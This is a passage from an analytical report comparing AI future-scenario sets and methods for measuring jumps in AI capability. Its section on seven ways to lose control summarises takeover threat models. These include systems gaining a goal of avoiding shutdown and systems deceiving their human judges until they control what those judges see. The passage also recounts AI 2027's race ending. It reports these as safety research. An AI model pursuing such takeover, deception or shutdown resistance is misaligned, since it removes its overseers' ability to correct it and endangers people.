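A difference of one point means little. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, and the chart description for Augmented Growth puts cooperation at about 4.

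The three trajectories work as classes, and the scenarios within them work as variants. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe equally capable AI, in places with almost the same wording. In Augmented Growth, firms adopt AI at about the pace of smartphone adoption in the 2010s, people stay involved in most tasks, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, adoption is faster than for any earlier technology, and only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs. Few other sets vary deployment this clearly while holding capability fixed.

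The sudden changes in the new set are mainly economic. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both include large, sudden shifts in the workforce from 2029. Sudden breakthroughs in capability appear only in the outlooks beyond 2030. In Slow Burn, researchers might find a new kind of AI that institutions are unprepared for, and full automation of AI research might follow Transformation Economy.

### Yes-or-no questions and a single story

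The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak classified futures in 2023 by asking a short series of questions. They first ask whether AI progress will run out of steam fairly soon. If so, the future is AI-Fizzle. Otherwise they ask whether civilisation will continue in a recognisable form, and then whether the result will be good or bad:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation continues recognisably | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
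| Civilisation changes beyond recognition | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

The name "Paperclipalypse" refers to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI destroys humanity while making paperclips. The questions include no dates and concern where AI leads, not how it gets there. Paperclipalypse could therefore follow either a sudden leap in one afternoon or fifty years of steady progress.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a single main path with two endings. AI takes over more and more of the work of AI research, and progress accelerates through 2027. The path splits late that year, when the leading company finds evidence that its most advanced system is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes the time to build safer systems, and control stays with humans,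 but only a very small group of them.

These are two variants of one class, because the takeoff is the same until the company makes its decision. The acceleration is mostly a change in rate, but deployment changes more abruptly. In the story, the company uses stronger systems internally for months before releasing a cheap model in July 2027 that can do the work of a remote employee.

*AI 2027* also gave other forecasters figures to use. The Centre for Future Generations notes that *AI 2027* projected 3.4-fold annual growth in the leading company's computing power. For its own scenarios, the Centre assumed that the largest training runs would initially grow 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Takeoff, and that growth would slow more sharply in Plateau, so the gap between the two keeps widening. The Centre does not treat computing power as a direct measure of capability, which also depends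 on factors such as algorithmic efficiency.

### Seven ways to lose control

Researchers who study AI takeover need finer distinctions among bad outcomes. In a takeover, AI systems with goals people would reject make the most consequential decisions about the future. The best-known stories of how this might happen differ in whether capability jumps, whether one system takes over or many do, and what kind of misalignment causes the takeover.

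Misalignment is "outer" if developers train a system on an objective that differs from what they want, such as raising production regardless of the harm. It is "inner" if the system acquires some other goal during training, such as avoiding being switched off.

Two of the seven stories involve a jump:

- **Brain in a box:** A single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Its misalignment can be outer or inner.
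- **Flash economy:** Several systems with outer misalignment become superintelligent within months and divide industry among themselves.

Capability grows without a jump in the other five:

- **What failure looks like, part 1:** Many systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes, and human influence gradually fades. The misalignment is outer.
- **What failure looks like, part 2:** Many systems acquire unintended goals and seize control during a crisis. The misalignment is inner.
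- **Another alignment failure story:** Many systems learn to make the world look good to their human judges, and eventually control what those judges can see. The misalignment is outer.
- **Production web:** Many systems maximise output until they use up resources that people need to survive. The misalignment is outer.
- **Soft takeoff with a decisive winner:** One system invests in its own improvement until nobody can resist it. Its misalignment can be outer or inner.

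Paul Christiano wrote the first three of these five. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote the production web and flash economy stories, and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the fifth.

A sudden jump matters because it changes what else has to be explained in a scenario. If a system becomes unstoppable in a few days, nobody has time to react, but if the same process takes ten years, there has to be a reason why people kept deploying dangerous systems despite the warning signs. The usual reason is competition between companies. The production web scenario is close to a slow version of flash economy, and the extra time gives people more opportunities to regulate or correct the systems.

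### The sets side by side

| Set | What separates the classes | What makes a variant | Horizon | Whether jumps appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress and concentration of development | Two endings in each class | Endings from late 2028 to 2032 | In some endings, without a class of their own |
| OECD | Pace of progress | "Potential variations" in each class | 2030 | Without a class of their own |
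| UK, 2023 | Scores on five parameters | No separate level of variants | 2030 | Without a score of their own |
| UK, 2026 | Three capability trajectories | Five other parameters | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | In the workforce from 2029, and in capability mainly after 2030 |
| Aaronson and Barak | Up to three yes-or-no questions | No variants | No date | No, because the questions concern outcomes |
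| *AI 2027* | One class only | Two endings after one decision | 2027, with endings that run to 2030 and beyond | A steep rate change in capability and an abrupt release |
| Seven takeover stories | Jump in capability, number of systems and kind of misalignment | Different objectives within some stories | No date | Yes, as one of the criteria |

The number of scenarios in a set is a poor guide to how much the set covers. The Centre and the British government each present five, but the Centre's five are classes containing ten endings, while the five in the newer British set are variants within three classes. *AI 2027* has fewer scenarios than any other set here, but it describes events in far more detail than Aaronson and Barak do in their five.

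The sets also influenced one another, so their agreement on the importance of capability is weaker evidence than if they had been independent. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, advised both the Centre and the Government Office for Science. Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, was among the Centre's experts. The Centre was also encouraged by the first British set, which used the same method of combining parameters. An independent group of hospital managers or trade unionists might have started with adoption or jobs instead of capability.

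### Steady capability and sudden adoption

A hypothetical scenario illustrates what the classifications can and cannot represent. In it, AI capability keeps improving at its 2026 pace until 2030. Firms adopt AI slowly at first, but over a few months in 2028 most of them hand much of their office work to AI agents. Several developers have comparable systems, many people change jobs, and no disaster follows.

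This scenario fits easily into just one class in the OECD set, Progress Continues, because the classes concern capability alone. The same class would also include a future in which firms took until 2045 to adopt the same systems, so a labour ministry that used only the class name would have no warning of what happens in 2028.

The newer British set gives two equally good answers. On its six scales, the invented future might score 3 for capability, 3 for access, 4 for security, 5 for adoption, 3 for job displacement and 3 for cooperation. One simple measure of fit is to add up the differences from each scenario's scores:

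- Augmented Growth: 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5
- Transformation Economy: 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 5

The other three scenarios are at least 8 points away. The exact tie depends on the invented scores, but the overlap is real, because the future has the rapid adoption of Transformation Economy without that scenario's two dominant companies. This result is consistent with the Government Office for Science's statement that its scenarios can overlap and that the world could move from one to another. The scores don't capture the jump itself, because a slow rise to the same level of adoption by 2030 would also earn a 5.

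No scenario in the first British set fits this future well. The only one with an adoption score above 3, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, also has the highest capability score. The researchers partly filled this gap when they turned AI Disrupts the Workforce into Transformation Economy. They raised its adoption score from 3 to 5, reasoning that AI could hardly displace workers on a large scale unless many firms used it.

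Big AI is the closest of the Centre's classes to the invented future. In that story, adoption spreads because agents become reliable enough, without a sudden technical leap. This is also a plausible cause of the rush in 2028. By that year in "The agent economy", some multinationals require staff to use agents for all their work while others are slow to change. A planner could add a variant in which the slow firms all follow within months. Plateau is a worse match because it assumes incremental adoption. Even Big AI is an imperfect match, because the Centre's definition of gradual progress mentions a plateau and the invented future has none.

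The Centre considered a parameter for "quick AI uptake", meaning that more than a billion people use AI every week. It left this out of the core nine because uptake seemed to depend on other things, such as capability and competition. The threshold would also be of little help, because ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and the world could pass a billion without any of the changes that make 2028 unusual.

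Aaronson and Barak's questions lead to either Futurama or AI-Dystopia, because progress has not fizzled out and civilisation is still recognisable. The remaining question is whether the result is good, and people who agree about every event could answer it differently. The owner of a small firm that can suddenly afford legal advice might choose Futurama, while a clerk who has lost her job might choose AI-Dystopia.

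This future doesn't fit *AI 2027*, where AI is far above human ability by the end of 2028 in both endings. It fits the takeover stories only if people later lose control, and it would then be classed as slow, because only a jump in capability counts as fast. That label would be slightly misleading, because rapid adoption could give AI systems control of much of the economy before anyone had found the systems' faults.

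### Rehearsing a policy and estimating a risk

Officials who want to test a policy need a few contrasting scenarios that put it under strain. The scenarios can overlap, because testing a retraining programme against two similar ones does no harm. The scenarios must also leave out the policy being tested, so the Government Office for Science assumes no UK government intervention in any of its scenarios, although it thinks it implausible that a government would do nothing until 2030.

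An analyst estimating a risk needs classes that do not overlap and that together cover every possibility. Otherwise the probabilities will not add up correctly. Suppose the analyst gives Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy a 30 percent chance each, and 10 percentage points of each figure cover futures that fit both classes. Adding the two gives 60 percent, but the chance that at least one class fits is 50 percent.

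Dull futures matter as well. For example, an analyst might give slow progress a 40 percent chance and expect serious harm in 5 percent of those futures, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The overall risk is:

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 percent

If the analyst leaves out slow progress because it makes for a boring exercise, the estimate rises to 20 percent.

Policy sets often leave out some kinds of scenario for good reasons. The first British set deliberately had no largely benign scenario, since officials learn little from a future with no difficult decisions. The researchers added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to balance risks with opportunities. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the new set, it assumed advanced AI and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It wanted to know how hospitals and care services would use such systems, so the two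 slow scenarios were less relevant. Those three scenarios alone would be a poor basis for estimating how likely AI is to harm patients.

Risk analysts also have to account for government action. Regulation after an early accident could prevent a later one, so a model that leaves out government action would probably overestimate the danger. The slow takeover scenarios depend heavily on such responses. In each, people fail to stop AI systems over a long period, and analysts have to estimate how likely that failure is.

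The OECD's four classes come closest to serving both purposes, because they cover the whole range of progress and would not overlap if the boundaries between them were clear. An analyst could give each class a probability and then estimate the chance of rapid adoption within it. Officials could rehearse only the cases that worried them most, including the rush of 2028, while the analyst's forecast still included the less dramatic ones.

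## What counts as a jump in AI capability, and how large is it?

Most scenario sets mention sudden changes without giving their size. A new model described as far better than anyone expected could represent six months of ordinary progress or twenty years, and a government would need very different plans for each. AI Impacts' measure can express the size of such jumps in years of past progress, but the result depends heavily on which trend and metric are used.

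### Counting in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new record with the rate of progress before it:

size of jump = (gain since the last record / past gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a technology reached 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new design now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the researchers count growth in multiples instead. If a technology used to double every 20 years and then quadruples overnight, the jump is 40 years.

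The formula subtracts the years that passed, so it measures how early a level arrives rather than how abruptly. A field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth in one day scores zero. That suits researchers who want to know whether past trends predicted a level, but people living through that day would still find the change sudden.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equals more. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the new record clearly departs from an established trend. Where earlier records are few or erratic, a point far above the fitted line is less surprising. The method requires at least two earlier records and excludes the start of a trend. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, raises the number of those scooters from zero to one, which equals infinitely many years of progress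 but is not very informative about technology.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports this method's results for 37 technological trends. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century in at least one trend, and five others produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too unclear to make the departure remarkable. Most of the sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), which gives the full results and counts 38 trends.

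| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | About 9,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
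| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
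| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several famous inventions are missing from the study's list of large jumps. Penicillin caused no jump in American syphilis deaths. It may not have worked much better than the previous drug, and its main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant to take. The two AI trends in the study also contained no jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that they were rarely four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries in an image-recognition contest that had existed for just two years.

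Jumps tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had such a change at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

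### How the trend decides the answer

The Pyramid of Djoser shows how much depends on the shape of the curve. In the data that Grace cites, the tallest structures took 7,000 years to go from 5 to 13 metres, and then the pyramid reached 62.5 metres. A rough calculation gives:

- Straight line: 7,000 × (62.5 − 13) / (13 − 5) = about 43,000 years
- Exponential: 7,000 × ln(62.5 / 13) / ln(13 / 5) = about 11,500 years

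Neither calculation subtracts the time since the previous record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* gives about 9,000 years, using an exponential trend and a fuller list of records.

The size of the jump also depends on the earlier records. The 13-metre figure is for the Anu Ziggurat, a raised platform in Mesopotamia, and Grace wonders whether it omits a temple on top that looks about as tall as the platform. If the true height was 26 metres, the exponential trend gives a jump of about 3,700 years instead of 11,500. The pyramid was thousands of years early under every one of these assumptions, so it still counts as a large jump even though its exact size is uncertain.

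The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends much more on the trend assumed. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. There is no long record of ship sizes in general, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships. Assuming an exponential trend, the ship was 416 years ahead by cargo capacity and 407 years ahead by weight.

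But warships had been growing faster than exponentially. Their cargo capacity fits a hyperbola well, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, in this case about 1869. That trend predicts ships of every size within 11 years of the *Great Eastern*'s launch in 1858, so no ship launched that year could be more than 11 years early. The jump therefore shrinks from about 400 years to 11 by capacity and 13 by weight. The hyperbola soon proved wrong, since by most measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

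A forecaster who expects AI progress to follow a hyperbola will almost never record a large jump, because the curve already predicts enormous gains in the near future.

AI Impacts limits this freedom with some conventions. It normally assumes a trend is linear or exponential and calculates the past rate from the first and last records of the chosen period. After one surprising record it keeps the old trend, but after two in a row it usually starts a new, faster one. These rules make the results more consistent, but researchers still have to decide where each period begins.

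### How the metric decides the answer

The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure then in existence. The first figure is so large because record heights had barely risen above the Egyptian pyramids in over four thousand years. The second metric drops a structure when it collapses or loses its spire, so shorter structures could later hold the record, and their heights were rising quickly by the 1880s.

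The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner, and for messages that long there was no jump.

Jumps are especially common in metrics that describe one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, rather than how well the product serves its purpose. In the AI Impacts study, product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics, possibly because few people were trying hard to improve those features. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but the German army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun years earlier if anyone had thought it worth the cost.

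The 2026 scores of AI models show the same dependence on the metric. In March 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts AI systems into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model at the time scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on 24 July, and the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September, less than six months after the benchmark's release.

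The formula barely captures this. It can't be applied to the July score, because only one earlier record existed. A straight line through the March and July scores rises by about 7.4 points a month, so the next 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months. They took about six weeks, which makes the jump three months. An exponential gives no jump, because the score had been doubling roughly every three weeks and then took six weeks to double again. Neither result deserves much weight, because each trend is fitted to only two scores.

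The score also depends on the test conditions. On the same day, the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and the model scored 99.9 percent. That harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. A forecaster who compared the July score with the 99.9 percent would find a jump of about eight months on the straight line instead of three, and most of the difference would come from the harness.

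The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, shows nothing unusual in the same period. It rose by about 5 points from April to September 2026, compared with nearly 6 expected from its trend of 14 points a year. Growth was also close to the trend over a longer period. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, a score of 167. At the trend rate, that 17-point gain would have taken about 14.5 months, so Astra was less than two months early.

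That result also depends on which trend the forecaster extends. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an older rate of about 8 points a year. Astra was about a year ahead of the older trend, but most of that lead comes from the faster growth since April 2024 rather than from Astra itself.

The two benchmarks give different results partly because they have different purposes. ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of problem that AI systems could hardly solve at the start of 2026, so the first models to make progress gained many points. The ECI averages over many abilities, so a steep rise in one raises the overall score only a little. The ECI is better evidence of whether AI capability in general jumped in 2026, and it suggests that it did not.

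But a smooth index can hide a jump in an ability that matters by itself, such as planning a cyberattack. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* makes the related objection that forecasters can often extend a straight line successfully but can't use it to predict what will happen in the world when it reaches a certain height, which is usually what they want to know.

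People had the same argument in 2020 over OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It looked like a jump in size because it had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had introduced four months before. However, its errors in predicting text fell about as much as the earlier models had led researchers to expect. In the discussion below *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, one reader accepted that GPT-3 was probably not a jump in anything important but objected to picking a single metric. The reader argued that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter, and that there are many such abilities, so smooth progress in one is only weak reassurance.

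### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about whether some jumps result only from how tasks are scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near zero through a range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

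Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric often creates the apparent jump. If a test gives credit for a five-digit sum only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3 percent. At 80 percent accuracy per digit it will score 33 percent, and at 95 percent it will score 77 percent. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the performance curve became much smoother. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

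Later work showed that the choice of scoring rule does not fully explain these jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then they began to improve. The pattern remained with a scoring rule that gives partial credit.

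An all-or-nothing score can be appropriate. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so accuracy on whole sums may describe an AI system's usefulness better than accuracy on individual digits.

Emergent abilities are also not necessarily jumps in AI Impacts' sense, because their curves plot performance against model size rather than time. If developers make their models slightly larger every month, an ability that rises steeply with size could still take a year to appear. It would arrive suddenly if a single release went from below the steep part of the curve to above it, which could happen with a tenfold increase in size like GPT-3's.

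### What could cause a jump

In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth consider two possible jumps in AI capability, one up to high-level machine intelligence (roughly human-level AI) and one from there to a much higher level.

The route to that level depends on what is missing just before developers reach it. If software is missing, the number of breakthroughs still needed determines how large the last step is. Martin and Eth assume for simplicity that the breakthroughs are about equally large, so the last one covers half of the remaining distance if two remain and one percent if 100 remain. They count about three major approaches in the history of AI and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. On that basis, they call at most two new approaches and nine smaller breakthroughs "few." The computer scientist Stuart Russell has named four breakthroughs that are still needed,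 although each might consist of several smaller ones.

Breakthroughs may not be equal in size, because some technologies do almost nothing until the last part is in place. Martin and Eth call this "missing gears" and give whole brain emulation as a likely example. A project that was 99 percent of the way to a software copy of a brain would probably not have a program with 99 percent of a person's abilities. In such a case, capability could jump even after a hundred breakthroughs, because the first ninety-nine would have produced little that anyone could use.

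If developers already have the right software and lack only computing power, a jump requires a small increase in computing power to make a large difference. A system with 90 percent of the necessary hardware would have to be far less capable than one with all of it. Martin and Eth suspect that whether this is true depends on the type of AI. AI Impacts doubts that it would come as a surprise, because if extra hardware brought disproportionate gains, developers would be using a great deal of it long before AI reached human level.

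Spare hardware could cause a jump beyond human level. In what researchers call a hardware overhang, human-level software arrives when the world already has far more computing power than one such system needs. The developer could then run a million copies, or run one copy much faster, without building more hardware. AI Impacts objects that nearly all software is easy to copy, and that this rarely causes a jump because a new program usually replaces many copies of a slightly worse one. A better audio player can reach a billion devices in a week, but those devices could already play music. The objection is convincing if somewhat weaker AI is already in wide use, but not if the new system is far ahead of its predecessors, because the spare hardware then makes an existing jump larger.

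Developers might also overshoot, so that the first system to pass human level is well above it, just as a company trying to build a car faster than a horse might build one three times as fast. This is more likely if improvements near human level are easy. It is also more likely if the steps between generations are large, because a single step could then go from below human level to well above it.

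A large increase in spending can cause a jump without any new idea or missing part. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Nuclear weapons also used a newly discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material, so it is hard to say how much of the jump came from spending.

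### Thresholds: the flight of 1919

Many jumps have a simpler explanation, in which one quantity improves steadily but does not count until another passes a threshold. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record-holding passenger liner. AI Impacts calculates that their flight put the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of the old trend.

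Aeroplanes gained speed gradually over sixteen years, but those gains entered the speed record for ocean crossings all at once, when aeroplanes had enough range to cross. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed that the best liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles.

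The same thing happened with intercontinental missiles in 1957. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it has to be very fast to go far. It needs about 7,000 knots to cross the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The previous record, set by an aeroplane, was 288 knots, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break it by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who had followed rocket speeds could have predicted this.

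An AI system could pass a similar threshold. Suppose an AI works 50 times as fast as an engineer but loses track of any project that would take the engineer more than three days. The fastest way to finish a project of 40 working hours is still to employ a person. If the AI's limit rises gradually, the shortest time for that project falls from 40 hours to 48 minutes as soon as the limit passes 40 hours. Neither the AI's speed nor its limit has jumped, and a forecaster who had tracked them separately would have seen the change coming.

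There is a good economic argument that thresholds should cause fewer jumps in value than in technical performance. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful if their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be a jump in speed, but so expensive that buyers would gain little at first. Nuclear weapons fit this argument, since they were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight but not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction.

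The argument is weaker for AI if developers did not aim at the threshold or know where it was. A company that improves its model for general reasons might cross a valuable threshold at no extra cost, and its customers would get the whole benefit at once.

### Jumps without an explosion, and explosions without a jump

None of these causes requires AI to improve itself, and Martin and Eth model fast self-improvement separately, as an intelligence explosion.

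Under AI Impacts' formula, an explosion in AI capability can count as a series of shrinking jumps. In an invented example, an AI system gains 10 points on some measure in 12 months. It then helps with its own development, so the next three 10-point gains take 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks. If the forecaster compares each gain with the one just before it, the system is 6 months early, then 3 months, then 6 weeks. The jumps shrink as progress speeds up because the forecaster keeps updating the trend. A forecaster who kept the original rate of 10 points a year would find that the system made four years' progress in less than two.

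By contrast, a missing part could add 40 points in a day, after which progress might return to 10 points a year. This would be a jump of four years' progress without any feedback loop. AI Impacts accepts that a very fast feedback loop would feel much like a jump to the people living through it. But the advance signs of an explosion would include AI doing more and more of the research on AI, while there might be no advance signs of a missing part.

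### Is AI likely to be an exception?

AI Impacts originally called the base rate of large jumps extremely low and found no convincing reason to expect one near AGI. At that point it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. After the larger study, Grace wrote that jumps seemed more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one robust jump of more than a century. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year.

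The 32 percent figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 of them had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big, so 24 percent of the technologies had a big jump. He guessed that closer investigation would find a third of those 12 to be large and robust by AI Impacts' definition, which would be 8 percent of the 50 technologies.

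Sempere's list is less biased, but his judgements are rougher. He mostly read each technology's Wikipedia article and decided for himself, and he warned that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. A reader who had worked on the AI Impacts study compared the two lists. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly had a big jump, and found jumps in three, all large and robust. That is 43 percent, somewhat more than Sempere's guess of a third, but seven cases are too few to tell whether the true rate differs from his guess.

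The same reader suggested that AI is more like a broad field, such as robotics, than a single device. Such a field contains many technologies, so at least one of them will probably jump eventually, but most such jumps will not matter much. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would worry few people, while one in predicting international politics might worry many. For the same reason, a jump is much more likely at some point in the whole history of AI than just as AI reaches human level.

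One argument that AI is unlike other technologies is that intelligence may be simple, so a single insight could supply most of it. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing jumps. Much of AI's success since 2020 came from applying known methods on a larger scale, which also counts somewhat against the argument.

Another argument is that AI will have a large effect when it overtakes people, because a machine slightly worse than a worker may be worth little, while one slightly better may replace such workers everywhere. AI Impacts answers that workers differ in skill and that the gap between person and machine differs from task to task, so AI will overtake people gradually. This reply is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but less so for a single task that many people do to about the same standard.

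The argument from uneven skills is stronger. An AI system has to reach a minimum level in every skill that a job needs, and by the time it reaches the last one it may be far above human level in the others. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before the machine can replace them, as drivers already do with navigation. But it accepts that this isn't possible for some strengths. A person who has to steer, for example, can't use a computer's faster reactions. The flight of 1919 is a historical example, because a liner could not use an aeroplane's speed.

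The base rate is therefore reasonable evidence against a jump of a century, but much weaker evidence about the jumps that AI planners usually worry about. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress. At the ECI's present rate, ten years of progress is 140 points, more than three times the 41 points that separate GPT-4, released in March 2023, from GPT-6 Astra. A two-year jump would be 28 points, more than the gain from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to Astra, and the historical study would not have counted it.

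A commenter on Sempere's post made a similar calculation about spending. A secret trillion-dollar American project that finished the next day would have cost 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of 2020, but developers were already increasing their computing power so quickly that it would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. Such a project could change the balance of power between countries and still fall below the threshold.

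Smaller jumps are presumably more common than large ones, but nobody can yet say from this evidence how much more common. Grace lists the distribution of smaller jumps among the questions still to be studied. Her colleagues' data could help answer that question, but a useful answer for AI would need trends that set a new record every few months, and most of the historical trends set records far less often.

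## Where can a jump be placed in a set of scenarios?

Scenario planners often leave out sudden jumps. Those who include them can treat a jump as a value of a parameter, a separate class, a branch within each class, or a wild card, an improbable event with a large effect that planners add to a finished scenario to test it. Depending on this choice, the same jump can turn three scenarios into nine or leave the three unchanged.

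### How often planners leave jumps out

Scenario researcher Philip van Notten and his colleagues compared how 22 scenario studies handled discontinuities. Half had none. According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works that evaluate scenario planning, ten of the 11 studies with a discontinuity came from intuitive exercises, in which people develop stories from qualitative knowledge, often in group sessions. None of the studies that relied on models included a discontinuity.

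Twenty-two studies, all from 2005 or earlier, are too few to give a reliable rate for scenario sets today. But the Hart-Rudman Commission, led by two former US senators, came to a similar conclusion in 1999 after reviewing 20 American studies on national security. It found that all 20 tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely looked at possibilities that could produce something startling. It was possible to look further, since the commission's own main report warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States before those of September 2001.

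Some sets also seem more varied than they are. In *An updated scenario typology*, van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) examined about 70 scenario studies and separated trend scenarios, which extend existing trends, from peripheral ones, which follow a discontinuous path and include unlikely or extreme events. They judged that many exercises claiming to offer alternatives were "at best only marginally unconventional". In his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall*, van Notten (2005) concluded that planners do not routinely consider discontinuity. He thought organisations should encourage curiosity about possible breaks instead of simply commissioning a study.

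The main AI sets do better than this, although few give sudden changes a class or a score of their own.

### Why planners prefer smooth paths

In *Global Discontinuity*, Rothman, Raskin and colleagues (2023) give four reasons why scenarios about the world's society and environment favour continuity. They draw on their experience in the field and did not measure how much each reason matters.

The most general reason for leaving jumps out is a belief that the world changes gradually, or at least a hope that surprises average out over time. After the 2008 financial crisis, many scenario analysts concluded that short-lived events would not significantly affect long-term patterns. That may be reasonable for a century-long scenario, but many AI scenario sets end around 2030, and a jump equal to one year of progress is a quarter of a four-year horizon.

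Researchers also leave jumps out of scenarios because they are cautious about speculating. Rothman and colleagues think this caution produces bad science in scenario work, because a future without any jumps is arguably the least plausible of all. Their argument is convincing for scenarios that cover a century but weaker for those that cover a few years, since very large jumps were rare in any single year of the historical trends AI Impacts studied.

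Politics also limits the choice of scenarios, because when governments take part, cautious officials from many countries have to agree on them. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, and the need for agreement ruled out even imaginative titles. Rothman and colleagues contrast this with the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, whose non-governmental structure gave its writers more freedom. But they also list it among the assessments whose scenarios followed smooth paths, so politics can't be the whole explanation.

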